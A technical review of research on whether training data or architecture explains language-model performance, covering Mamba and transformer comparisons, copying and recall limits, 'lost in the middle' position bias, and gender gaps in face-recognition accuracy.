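Changing the training data moves the average test loss by up to 0.87, while changing the architecture moves it by at most 0.16. But about two-thirds of Mamba's gain from training on FineWeb-Edu instead of C4 comes from MMLU alone, and C4 gives slightly better results on two of the other four tests. MMLU loss is also unsteady, at 3.26 for a Mamba with 368 million parameters and 2.14 for one with 421 million.

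In all four pairs trained on FineWeb-Edu or C4, Llama and Mamba had nearly the same loss on text like their training data, but Llama's loss on the Pile was 0.08 to 0.17 lower. The Pile includes computer code, which repeats names and phrases, so Llama's advantage may come from better copying, but the study did not test this.

In the first version of their paper, Mayilvahanan and colleagues named the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, as a second major influence, but in the version published at ICML in 2025 they call its effect minor. There they measure loss in bits per byte of text, because losses per token are not comparable between tokenizers that produce tokens of different lengths. Some published models still lie off the line. The researchers suspect the cause is weight tying, in which a network uses the same weights to read tokens in and to predict them. Weight tying is part of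 the architecture, so if they are right, at least one architectural choice can move a model off the line.

Later work has mostly accepted the result. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calls it "perplexity-capability correspondence", and *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching limited data, fall on a single curve relating validation loss to test performance. But *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that models with similar pretraining loss can perform differently on later tasks.

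Mixture-of-experts models are a clearer exception. Each of their layers contains many small subnetworks, or experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues trained such models on the same 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer (*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, 2025). More experts always lowered the training loss. Results on HellaSwag and on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, improved as the loss fell, but results on the GSM8K mathematics problems got worse beyond a certain point. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token did better at mathematics.

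The number of experts is an architectural choice, so architecture can shift the line relating pretraining loss to performance on some tasks. But Nakamura and colleagues produced similar gaps by changing the learning rate and the initial weights. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) also varied how many experts were in use and found that errors on several kinds of task followed the pretraining loss closely.

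### The forerunner in vision

The method comes from research on image classifiers. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a re-creation of the ImageNet test set. CLIP, the model trained to match images with captions, lost only 6. It differed from the others in several ways, and Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, set out to find which one mattered. They used a measure called effective robustness:

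ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on ImageNet, acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed test set, and β gives the typical accuracy on the changed set for ImageNet models with the same acc₁. If models with 75% on ImageNet typically get 63% on ImageNetV2, a model that gets 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 6 points.

There were five possible causes:

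- **Captions in training.** The researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained the same ResNet-50 image network on either the captions or the category labels. Both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, far below CLIP.
- **The contrastive objective.** Methods that use this kind of objective on ImageNet images without text gave little or no effective robustness.
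- **Prompts at test time.** Over a hundred experiments with different wordings and class names produced no real gain.
- **The number of images.** Earlier studies had shown that training on a random subset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.
- **The kind of images.** A CLIP model trained on 15 million varied Flickr images scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the changed test sets. A classifier trained on the same images, with labels found by simple word matching in the captions, scored 35.7% and 18.8%. Both were more robust than ImageNet models.

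Fang and colleagues concluded that the training images were almost entirely responsible. OpenAI has not released the 400 million images used to train the original CLIP, so the team could not vary them, and their own models were much less accurate than the original.

*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) later studied more accurate models. Models trained with a vision-language objective were less robust than ordinary classifiers trained on data of the same quantity and diversity. This supports the view that captions are not the source of CLIP's robustness, but it also suggests that the objective itself has some effect.

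### How far along the line

A loss-to-loss plot does not show how much training each model needed, so two architectures can share a line even if one needs twice as much text to reach the same point on it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues accept this and advise developers to choose the architecture that trains most efficiently.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, measured this difference in efficiency. They trained three designs on identical data with the same settings: a transformer, a recurrent model and a hybrid. The recurrent model uses Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a fixed-size state as Mamba does. The hybrid has one attention layer after every three of these. The researchers trained each design at seven sizes, up to about a billion parameters, measured the loss at five amounts of text, and fitted this equation:

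L(N, D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. The second term is the loss due to limited model size, and the third is the loss due to limited training text.

With both exponents fixed at 0.22, b was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. Because the exponent is small, this 12% difference means the hybrid needs about 44% less text to bring the third term to the same value. E and a did not differ clearly between the two models. When the researchers let the exponents vary too, the estimates became so uncertain that none of the coefficients differed clearly.

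A hybrid with 7 billion parameters, trained for comparison with Olmo 3, reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and the same MMLU accuracy with 49% fewer. If MMLU accuracy depended only on the loss, the two savings would be equal. The hybrid may therefore have slightly higher MMLU accuracy at the same loss, or the difference may be noise in the MMLU scores.

This larger comparison is less strictly controlled than the smaller ones because some training settings changed. In three-quarters of Olmo 3's attention layers, each token can attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens, and the hybrid replaces those layers. The result therefore does not show that a hybrid beats a transformer with full attention in every layer.

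### Copying and looking things up

A fixed-size state limits how much a model can copy. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove that a model with such a state must make errors on random strings at a rate of

error > 1 − |S| / V^L

where |S| is the number of different states, V is the number of letters in the alphabet and L is the length of the string. The model has to write the copy from its state alone, so if two strings leave it in the same state, it copies at least one of them wrongly. A 10-bit state has 1,024 possible values, while there are 17,576 three-letter strings, so the model must fail on at least 94% of them. By contrast, a small transformer with two layers can copy very long strings. It finds where the last few letters occurred before and outputs the letter that came next.

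The researchers then trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the Mamba models. In another experiment, all the models learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters perfectly. On longer strings, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost at once, while the transformers' fell more gradually. A transformer with a specially designed way of encoding position remained almost perfect up to 1,000 letters.

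A lookup task shows the effect of memory more directly. The model receives a sequence and a short key taken from it, and has to output what followed the key. When the key comes after the sequence, the model has to store the whole sequence, and Mamba did badly on sequences longer than those in training. Its accuracy stayed perfect on longer sequences when the key came first, where the model only has to detect the key and output what follows.

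Published language models show the same weakness. The Pythia transformers and the Mamba state-space models were trained on the same text collection, the Pile, with the same tokenizer. Jelassi and colleagues gave them an invented phone book and asked for one person's number. When the book had 70 or more entries, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Yet Mamba models generally have slightly lower perplexity on the Pile than Pythia models of the same size. Similar perplexity on the same data therefore does not guarantee similar performance on every task.

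Recall also affects the loss. *Zoology* (2023) compares 17 language models, some built with attention and others with gated convolutions, which, like state-space models, do not use attention. It attributes 82% of the perplexity gap between the two groups to associative recall, the skill needed to complete "blicket 7, dax 2, blicket" with "7". An attention model with 70 million parameters was better at associative recall than a gated-convolution model with 1.4 billion.

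### Memory limit or training difficulty?

The memory limit cannot explain every failure. A state made up of a thousand 32-bit numbers can hold 32,000 bits, far more than the roughly 1,410 bits in a random string of 300 letters. Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have enough memory and still not learn to use it.

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, argue that training difficulty is the main problem. In more than 3,000 runs on recall and copying, transformers succeeded over a wide range of learning rates, while Mamba succeeded only in a narrow range that an earlier study had partly missed. With a finer search over learning rates, Mamba could recall pairs from sequences much longer than its layers are wide.

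The shape of the network mattered too, as their results for copying show.

| | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

Mamba looks almost incapable of copying when researchers match parameter counts by adding layers, but it copies perfectly when they widen the layers instead, which also enlarges the state. In single-layer models, the usual ranking on recall reverses, with Mamba scoring 99% and attention 2%. Adding a short convolution to the attention layer raises its score to 99%.

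These results weaken the earlier evidence from models trained on copying, but the proven limit still applies to long enough texts. Okpekpe and Orvieto tested only artificial tasks, so their work does not explain the phone-book result either. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) finds that transformers and state-space models retrieve information in the same two steps. Some components summarise each segment of the text and later ones pick out the relevant summary, though this pattern is less sharp in state-space models.

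*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that large-scale pretraining does not remove transformers' difficulty with copying and retrieval when an item occurs more than once, though targeted fine-tuning can. Transformers also have trouble tracking values that change, such as the value of a after a program sets a, b and c to 1, 2 and 3 and then swaps a and c. When Merrill and colleagues trained models on such programs, the transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of updates grew, while the recurrent model and the hybrid stayed nearly perfect. When the models had to look up one bit in a list of 128, the transformer was nearly perfect and the hybrid also did well, but the recurrent model scored 68%, where guessing gives 50%.

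### Hybrids trained on the same data

Hybrids have also done well on ordinary language tests. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) compared a hybrid and a transformer, each with 8 billion parameters, trained on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. The hybrid scored higher on all 12 standard tasks, though it had trailed on MMLU early in training. Bae and colleagues trained smaller models with equal compute and found that hybrids beat models with a single kind of layer by up to 2.9% in accuracy.

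Further training can change which model scores higher. After pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid led Olmo 3 by 3.7 points on mathematics and trailed by 2.5 on code. After the next stage, which used a more selective mix of data, it led by 1.4 points on mathematics and 0.8 on code.

A reported gain can also combine the effects of several changes. On RULER, a test of retrieval from long inputs, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. But the two models were adapted to long inputs with different methods. With Olmo 3's method, the hybrid scored 76.9, which reduces the gap from 14.1 points to 6.0. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored higher.

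Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, show that architectures with similar average losses can have different abilities. They compared the token-by-token losses of billion-parameter models trained on the same data. Late in training, the transformer and the purely recurrent model had about the same average loss. On tokens that completed a repeated run of five tokens, however, the recurrent model's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher, so the transformer gave the correct token a probability about 11% to 22% higher. The recurrent model was better at predicting nouns, verbs and similar words that did not complete a repeated phrase, and the two differences roughly cancelled in the average.

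A model with lower loss can still be worse at retrieval, even when the models compared have similar architectures. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) compares variants of Mamba with about 500 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. One modified version, HM-75, had a lower loss than Mamba 2 (3.064 against 3.079) and scored 1.0 point higher on a set of recall tests, but 2.1 points lower at finding facts planted in longer texts. Each model had only one training run, so another seed might change the ranking.

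## Why language models miss information in the middle of long inputs

How well a language model retrieves a fact also depends on where the fact appears in the input. In 2023, Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when the document came first or last and lowest when it came in the middle, so accuracy plotted against position forms a U shape. They called this "lost in the middle". It is one form of position bias, a model's tendency to treat the same content differently depending on its place in the input.

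Language models may miss information in the middle of long inputs because the transformer's design gives the first and last tokens more influence than the rest. The training text could also be the cause. If useful information tends to appear at the start of a document or just before the current word, a model will learn to give those positions more weight.

### Do current models still show it?

Large models hardly show this effect in the original kind of test. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used sets of 20 documents and moved the one containing the answer between five positions. The table gives the gap in accuracy between each model's best and worst positions, in percentage points.

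| | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Even a model with no bias would have a gap above zero, because its five scores would differ by chance. With 500 questions per language, GPT-5.2's 2.1-point gap in English amounts to about 10 questions. The gap also doesn't show which position was best, so a large gap doesn't necessarily mean a U-shaped pattern. Twenty documents are far less text than these models can accept, so the test does not settle what happens in much longer inputs.

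Position bias also depends on how the model answers. On multiple-choice questions, Li and colleagues moved the right answer between options A and D. Telling Qwen3-1.7B to think step by step cut the gap between positions from 15.3 points to 5.1 without changing the network.

Some systems have a strong position bias but are not weakest in the middle. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images using retrieved text passages. With ten passages, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 45.2% of the time when the useful passage came first, 32.3% when it came in the middle and 28.6% when it came last. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that some models favour the start and others the end, and that the bias shifts with the task and the length of the input.

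McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, looked for a U-shaped effect of position in a practical setting, the file of project rules that coding agents read at the start of each session. McMillan tried one rule at five different positions in a 250-line file and counted how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed it. The rule was to begin every new or changed function with a certain comment.

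| Place in the file | Top | One quarter down | Centre | Three quarters down | Bottom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functions that followed the rule | 67.7% | 63.2% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 61.8% |

The differences were not statistically significant. McMillan's claim that the study rules out effects above about 6 points seems too strong. The top and bottom differ by 5.9 points with a margin of error of about the same size, so a true difference of nearly 12 points would also fit the data. Still, there is little sign of a U-shaped pattern, since the two ends average 64.8% and the three positions between them average 63.7%.

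This result is weaker evidence about long inputs than it may seem. The agent reads the file first and then many pages of code, so the centre of the file is still near the start of the whole input. Applying a rule to every function also differs from finding a fact once.

### Averaging over earlier tokens

Most language models use causal attention, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Before training, the weights are random, so each token attends about equally to every token it can reach. Token *i* therefore takes roughly the average of tokens 1 to *i*. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) analyses the effect of repeating this averaging across layers.

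Take an input of four tokens. After one layer, the last token is a plain average, with a quarter from each. In the second layer it averages the four results of the first layer, which are themselves averages. Token 1 makes up all of the first result, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth. Token 2 is missing from the first result, token 3 from the first two, and token 4 from the first three. Their influence on the last token is therefore

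- token 1: ¼ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 0.52
- token 2: ¼ × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 0.27
- token 3: ¼ × (1/3 + 1/4) = 0.15
- token 4: ¼ × 1/4 = 0.06

Early tokens gain because they can reach the end by more routes. In a very long input, the influence of a token at relative position x, where x runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, is

ρ(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

for a network with H layers. With one layer the curve is flat, and every further layer moves influence towards the start.

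So far the example gives an advantage to tokens at the start but not at the end. Real transformers have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, so a token's own content can pass upwards without averaging. If each layer gives equal weight to the token itself and to the average, then over two layers a quarter of the signal skips both averages, half goes through one and a quarter goes through both. Token 4 gets ¼ × 1 + ½ × 0.25 + ¼ × 0.06 = 0.39. The other tokens get nothing from the first term, because a signal that skips both averages stays at its own position.

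The second row of the table shows the full result, a U-shaped curve. The last two rows extend the same calculation to six layers.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 layers, no residual connections | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 layers, half the weight on the token itself | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 6 layers, half the weight on the token itself | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
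| 6 layers, 90% of the weight on the token itself | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

With equal weights, the U disappears by the sixth layer, but it returns if the residual connection carries most of the signal. The design therefore doesn't guarantee a U. The shape depends on the number of layers and how strongly each one mixes the tokens, and training can change the mixing.

### Influence in untrained and trained networks

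Chowdhury tested the theory on Qwen2-0.5B, a transformer with 24 layers and about half a billion parameters, before any training. Chowdhury measured each token's influence using the gradient, which is how much the output would change if the token's input vector changed slightly. Across 2,048 tokens, influence was high at the start, low in the middle and very high at the last token.

When Chowdhury removed rotary position encoding from an untrained network, the curve kept almost exactly the same shape (rank correlation 0.99). Many researchers had blamed the bias on this encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on their position. In trained models this tends to favour nearby tokens. Rotating a random vector leaves it just as random, so the encoding should make no difference in an untrained network. Untrained GPT-2 models, which encode position in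 another way, also had a U-shaped curve.

This is good evidence that the U in gradients can exist without training data. The trained version of Qwen2-0.5B is harder to interpret. Its average curve over 200 texts was still a U, but the ratio between the highest and lowest influence had grown from about 100 to about 1,000. Chowdhury concludes that ordinary training does not overcome the bias built into the design, but the tenfold increase could also come from training text that rewards attention to both ends. After training, the peak at the end also covered the last 10% to 15% of the tokens instead of only the last one, and new peaks appeared where one document ended and another began.

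Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested the theory on ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They predicted each model's influence curve in three ways and compared each prediction with the measured gradients. They defined the error as the average distance influence would have to move to turn the predicted curve into the measured one, as a share of the input's length.

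| How the prediction treats residual connections | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| Leaves them out | 0.62 |
| Gives them half the weight in every layer | 0.60 |
| Uses the weight measured in each layer | 0.09 |

The half-and-half rule fails because nearly all the influence ends up at the first token, as the six-layer example suggests. With measured weights, the prediction for Falcon-RW-7B had an error of only 0.03, even though it used no information about the text's content. When the researchers strengthened or weakened the attention layers of six models, the influence of early and late tokens changed in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

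The design thus explains much of the influence curve. However, as Chowdhury points out, this explanation is not independent of training, because the researchers measured the weights in networks already trained on text. Herasimchyk and colleagues object in turn that Chowdhury's formula gives a curve that falls steadily and then jumps at the last token, rather than the broad U of trained models.

Neither study measured whether the models found the right answer, and both say that the link to retrieval remains open. There are reasons to doubt that it is close. The usual test puts the question after the documents, so the last token belongs to the question, and a peak at that one token doesn't raise the influence of the last document. Herasimchyk and colleagues also found a clear U in the gradients of the base version of Qwen3-8B, but in the English test by Li and colleagues, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B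 varied by only 3.5 points. The inputs were different, and the versions may have been too, so this isn't a strict comparison. Still, a token with little influence on average may have a lot when it holds the answer.

### Training answers at known positions

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured retrieval accuracy in networks small enough to train from scratch. They also proved that, in networks with causal attention and no residual connections, influence moves towards the first token as the network gets deeper. In the experiments, each input had eight labelled items followed by a query from the same class as at least one of them, and the network had to give the query's label. The test items came from new classes, as in the Omniglot experiments.

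In one set of runs, the matching item was equally likely to be in any of the eight places, so the training data had no position bias. To measure the networks' own bias, the researchers put identical items in two places and compared accuracy when the earlier one held the right label with accuracy when the later one did. Accuracy was higher when the earlier item held the right label, and the gap grew with network depth, whichever position encoding was used. This bias comes from the architecture, but it favours only the start of the input, with no recovery at the end.

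The researchers then trained two-layer networks on data in which the match was always the first or the last item. Networks with a position encoding showed a U-shaped curve of accuracy across match positions, slightly higher at the start than at the end. No other kind of training data they tried produced a U. When the match always came in the middle, networks with a position encoding learned to favour the middle.

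A causal network without position encoding learned to favour the start but not the end, although it was trained on matches at both. The data therefore determined the shape of the curve only in networks that could represent position, which is an interaction between data and architecture.

In these small networks, training data can override the preference for the start of the input. This does not show that large models have U-shaped performance because their training texts have answers at both ends, since, as Wu and colleagues point out, the position bias of natural language is unknown.

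### Recall tasks

*Lost in the Middle* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) argues that language models can show a U-shaped pattern, recalling the start and end of an input better than the middle, even when their training data does not favour the start. People who hear a list of words also remember the first and last ones best, and the paper uses two tasks from the psychology of memory, with lists of 64 random nouns.

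- In free recall, the model has to reproduce the whole list in any order. This is a long-term demand, which falls equally on every word.
- In running span, it has to reproduce only the last few words, between one and seven. This is a short-term demand. The model always needs the last word but seldom the seventh from the end.

A third group of models learned to do both tasks after each list. The researchers trained two sizes of GPT-2 and the Llama 3.2 1B architecture from scratch on every version. They trained a recurrent network and T5 only on free recall. T5 is a transformer whose encoder lets each token in the list attend to both earlier and later tokens.

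| | Free recall | Running span | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, small and large | nearly perfect, recall begins with the first words | later words recalled more often | U |
| Llama 3.2 1B | nearly perfect, recall begins with the first words | later words recalled more often | nearly perfect, recall begins at either end |
| Recurrent network | best on the first words | not tested | not tested |
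| T5 | flat | not tested | not tested |

The data can explain the advantage at the end, because the combined task requires the last words more often than the others. But no task requires the first words more often than those in the middle, so the advantage at the start must come from somewhere else. The two extra designs suggest that reading from left to right plays a part, since the recurrent network had this advantage and T5 did not. But T5 differs from the other networks in more than reading direction. It also has a separate encoder and decoder, and the decoder can attend to the whole encoded list.

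The evidence for an advantage at the start is also weaker for the transformers than the term "U-shaped" suggests. In free recall they got nearly every word right regardless of its position, so they showed a preference only in the order in which they produced the words. This was still true of Llama after training on both tasks. Starting with the first word and working forwards doesn't show that a model has forgotten the middle.

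A task closer to ordinary language modelling gave similar results. The model saw a list of symbols, then a short run from the list followed by blanks to fill in. When the run could come from anywhere in the list, or came mostly from near the end, accuracy was close to its maximum. When each trial had one run of either kind, accuracy was U-shaped across list positions. The U was pronounced in both GPT-2 models and much shallower in Llama.

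Attention sinks are heads that direct most of their attention to the first token, whatever it contains. Disrupting the layers that had strong sinks removed the U-shaped recall curve from the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks and lowered their recall across the whole list. Models trained only on running span hardly changed. The sinks therefore seem to support recall of the whole list as well as the advantage of its first words.

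Viewed as a crossed experiment, the study fills a complete row for the transformers but only one cell for each of the other designs. It therefore doesn't show whether T5 would produce a U-shaped curve after learning both tasks. If it did, the combined demands of the tasks would be enough by themselves to produce the curve. If T5 had an advantage only at the end, causal reading would be the likely source of the advantage at the beginning.

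### Larger models and other architectures

Training data can also change the curve in models of practical size. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) argues that a perfect reader would ignore the order of documents unless position gave a clue to which one holds the answer, in which case it would learn to discount some positions. The paper reports that four controlled changes to the training data moved the learned curve in the predicted directions. It then trains models to answer from a set of documents as if the one with the answer were the only one, and tests this method on six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. As with the stylised images for ResNet-50, changing a bias with new data doesn't prove that the old data caused it.

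To examine the effect of architecture, *Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) compared published models on 800 questions with ten documents each. The table shows differences in accuracy, in percentage points, for the Pythia transformer and two Mamba models, all trained on the Pile and with just under 3 billion parameters.

| | Answer at the start, compared with the middle | Answer at the end, compared with the middle |
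| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia (transformer) | +5.2 | +7.5 |
| Mamba | −0.1 | +7.7 |
| Mamba-2 | −1.8 | +10.5 |

Only the transformer did better with information at the start of the input. This fits the account based on causal attention. The training text alone cannot explain the difference, because it was the same for all three models. All three did better with information at the end, which is consistent with either account. Behera and colleagues caution that the models also differ in depth, position encoding and memory size.

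The result was less certain in a closer comparison, between an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 and a hybrid trained on the same data. The advantage for information at the start of the input was 0.8 points for Mamba-2 and 2.7 for the hybrid, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 4.4. Changing the data while keeping the architecture fixed had no detectable effect on the pattern either. A Mamba trained on another web collection, SlimPajama, had different overall accuracy but a curve of much the same shape. This is a weak test of whether training data causes the pattern, because the two collections may well place useful information in similar positions.

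Mamba and the recurrent network in the recall study both process text from left to right, but only the recurrent network was biased toward the start. This may be because free recall requires a network to retain the first words, which ordinary text seldom does. The two models also differ in design, and no study has trained both on the same task.

The prompt had as large an effect as the architecture. When Behera and colleagues put the question before the documents as well as after them, Mamba's advantage at the start rose from 0 to 10.3 points. Mamba also did better on the lookup task when the key came first. A different template cut the transformer's advantage from 7.0 points to 0.5.

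### An experiment that would divide the effect

Behera and colleagues propose training transformers, state-space models and hybrids on the same dataset with the same position encoding. This would isolate the effect of architecture but not measure the effect of the data. To measure that, researchers would need a crossed experiment that also varies where the answers appear in the training inputs. The table shows what a causal transformer should do in the extreme cases.

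| Position of answers in training | Curve if only the architecture matters | Curve if only the data matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally often everywhere | U | flat |
| Mostly in the middle | U | highest in the middle |
| Mostly at both ends | U | U |

The two accounts predict the same result in the last row, and ordinary text may fall in this row. Their predictions differ in the first two rows, which Wu and colleagues have tested with very small networks. They found a preference for the start of the input in one case and for the middle in the other, which doesn't completely match either account's predictions.

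Researchers should measure the advantages at the start and end of the input separately, because they may have different causes. They should include a transformer whose tokens can attend in both directions within the documents, to show what causal attention adds. If the averaging argument is right, the advantage at the start should also grow with the number of layers, so each architecture should be trained at several depths and with several seeds. Researchers could also record each network's gradients before and after training, to see whether networks whose gradients dip more in the middle of the input also find fewer answers there.

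Shuffling a set of separate documents is an easy way to control where the answers appear. Position is much harder to control in continuous text because the meaning depends on the order. A practical experiment would therefore pretrain each architecture on the same ordinary text, continue training on shuffled document sets with the answers in chosen positions, and test several model sizes. Pretraining would already have given the models some position bias, so the experiment would also need a control group of smaller models that skip pretraining.

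## Unequal error rates in face recognition

Face recognition systems often make more errors on women than on men, and their error rates also differ between racial groups. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, September 2026) reports that such gaps persist in the latest tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The gaps could come from the faces used in training, the design of the network or the test photographs. Most attempts to separate these causes concern gender.

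### How researchers measure the gap

Face recognition covers two tasks. In verification, a system decides whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone unlocks. It can mistake two different people for the same person (a false match) or mistake two photographs of one person for different people (a false non-match). In identification, it compares one photograph, the probe, with a gallery of many people and picks the closest, as when police search a database of mugshots.

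In both tasks, a network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the system measures how close the lists are. The rank of a probe is the number of gallery photographs of other people that are closer to it than any photograph of the right person. A rank of 0 means the system is right, and any higher rank is an error. A common measure of the gap between groups is

rank disparity = |average rank for men − average rank for women|

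Suppose four men have ranks of 0, 0, 0 and 4, and four women have ranks of 0, 0, 1 and 1. The average rank is 1 for the men and 0.5 for the women, so the rank disparity is 0.5, with the men worse off. But the system makes one error on the men and two on the women, so the error ratio (women's error rate divided by men's) is 2, with the women worse off. The rank disparity alone also doesn't show which group has the higher average rank.

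### Two explanations

One explanation is that the training data is unrepresentative. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020) notes that the training set of ArcFace, a widely used system, was only about 27% female. A network trained on few women learns less about how to tell women apart, so the remedy would be more balanced data.

*Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (Hooker, 2021) argues that a model's design, as well as its data, affects who is harmed. For example, accuracy for groups that are rare in the data can change with the length of training or the use of differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can learn from any one person's data. Hooker also doubts that better data alone can solve the problem, since real data is messy and designers cannot foresee every feature that will cause bias.

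The two positions are compatible. In Hooker's examples, data and design interact, because a group's small share of the data creates the risk of lower accuracy and the model's design affects how much accuracy the group loses. The two positions differ on how much of the gap would remain with balanced data and how much a different design could remove.

### Balancing the training faces

In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) trained the same ResNet-50 architecture 42 times, using two face collections, three training objectives and seven subsets with different mixes of men and women. The networks trained on equal numbers of men and women were still more accurate for men in 22 of 24 comparisons.

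With the most accurate combination of training data and objective, the accuracy gap between men and women was smallest when 75% of the training faces were women. (The study's abstract says the best mix has more men, but its results show the opposite.) The gap narrowed mainly because the network got worse at recognising men. On mugshots of white people, moving from 50% to 75% women lowered accuracy for men from 99.2% to 98.6% and raised accuracy for women only from 97.5% to 97.6%.

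Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, ran a crossed experiment on identification. They trained three networks, each with two heads, on 11 mixes of men and women from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. A head is a network's last layer together with its training objective. Every mix had the same number of people and photographs, and the test set was balanced. The first three columns below give the error ratio, and the last gives the difference in accuracy in percentage points.

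| | Trained on women only | Equal numbers | Trained on men only | Men's lead, equal numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileFaceNet, CosFace head | 0.76 | 1.54 | 3.53 | 2.1 |
| MobileFaceNet, ArcFace head | 0.71 | 1.50 | 3.35 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-50, CosFace head | 0.74 | 1.64 | 3.22 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-50, ArcFace head | 0.68 | 1.50 | 3.64 | 5.2 |
| ResNet-152, CosFace head | 0.77 | 1.61 | 3.71 | 3.9 |
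| ResNet-152, ArcFace head | 0.67 | 1.57 | 4.00 | 5.0 |

Changing the training data shifts the error ratio from about 0.7 to more than 3, while changing the network barely affects it when the data contains equal numbers of men and women. But the gap in men's favour, measured in percentage points, is about twice as large for the ResNets as for MobileFaceNet, because the ResNets make more errors on both groups. Whether architecture seems to matter therefore depends on whether researchers divide the error rates or subtract them.

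The gender mix of the test gallery also affects measured error rates. Networks mostly confuse people of the same gender, so adding more women to the gallery gives each woman more potential false matches. A gallery with few women can therefore hide the effect of training mostly on men. A ResNet-152 with a CosFace head trained on 90% men had an error ratio of 2.61 on the balanced test but only 1.49 on a test that was also 90% men. Researchers who split an unbalanced collection at random into training and test sets would see the lower figure.

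### Differences between the photographs

A dataset can have the same number of photographs for each group but contain less information about one group than another. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reviews an experiment that kept the trained network fixed and changed the test photographs. In a collection of mugshot-style images, the visible face filled 25% to 45% of the picture for most women and 45% to 70% for most men, partly because women's hair covered more of the face.

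The researchers masked the outer part of every picture and paired each woman's picture with a man's that showed nearly the same area of the face. The false non-match rate for white and African American women then equalled the men's or was slightly lower, although the network had trained mostly on men. The women's false match rate stayed higher than the men's. Hairstyle and face shape in the test pictures therefore seem to explain much of the gap in false non-matches, but not the gap in false matches.

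The same review questions the common claim that dark skin causes false matches. Among African American men, the pairs of different people that a network was most likely to confuse had about the same mix of skin tones as ordinary pairs. This test included only African American men, so it does not explain the differences between racial groups.

### A search for fairer architectures

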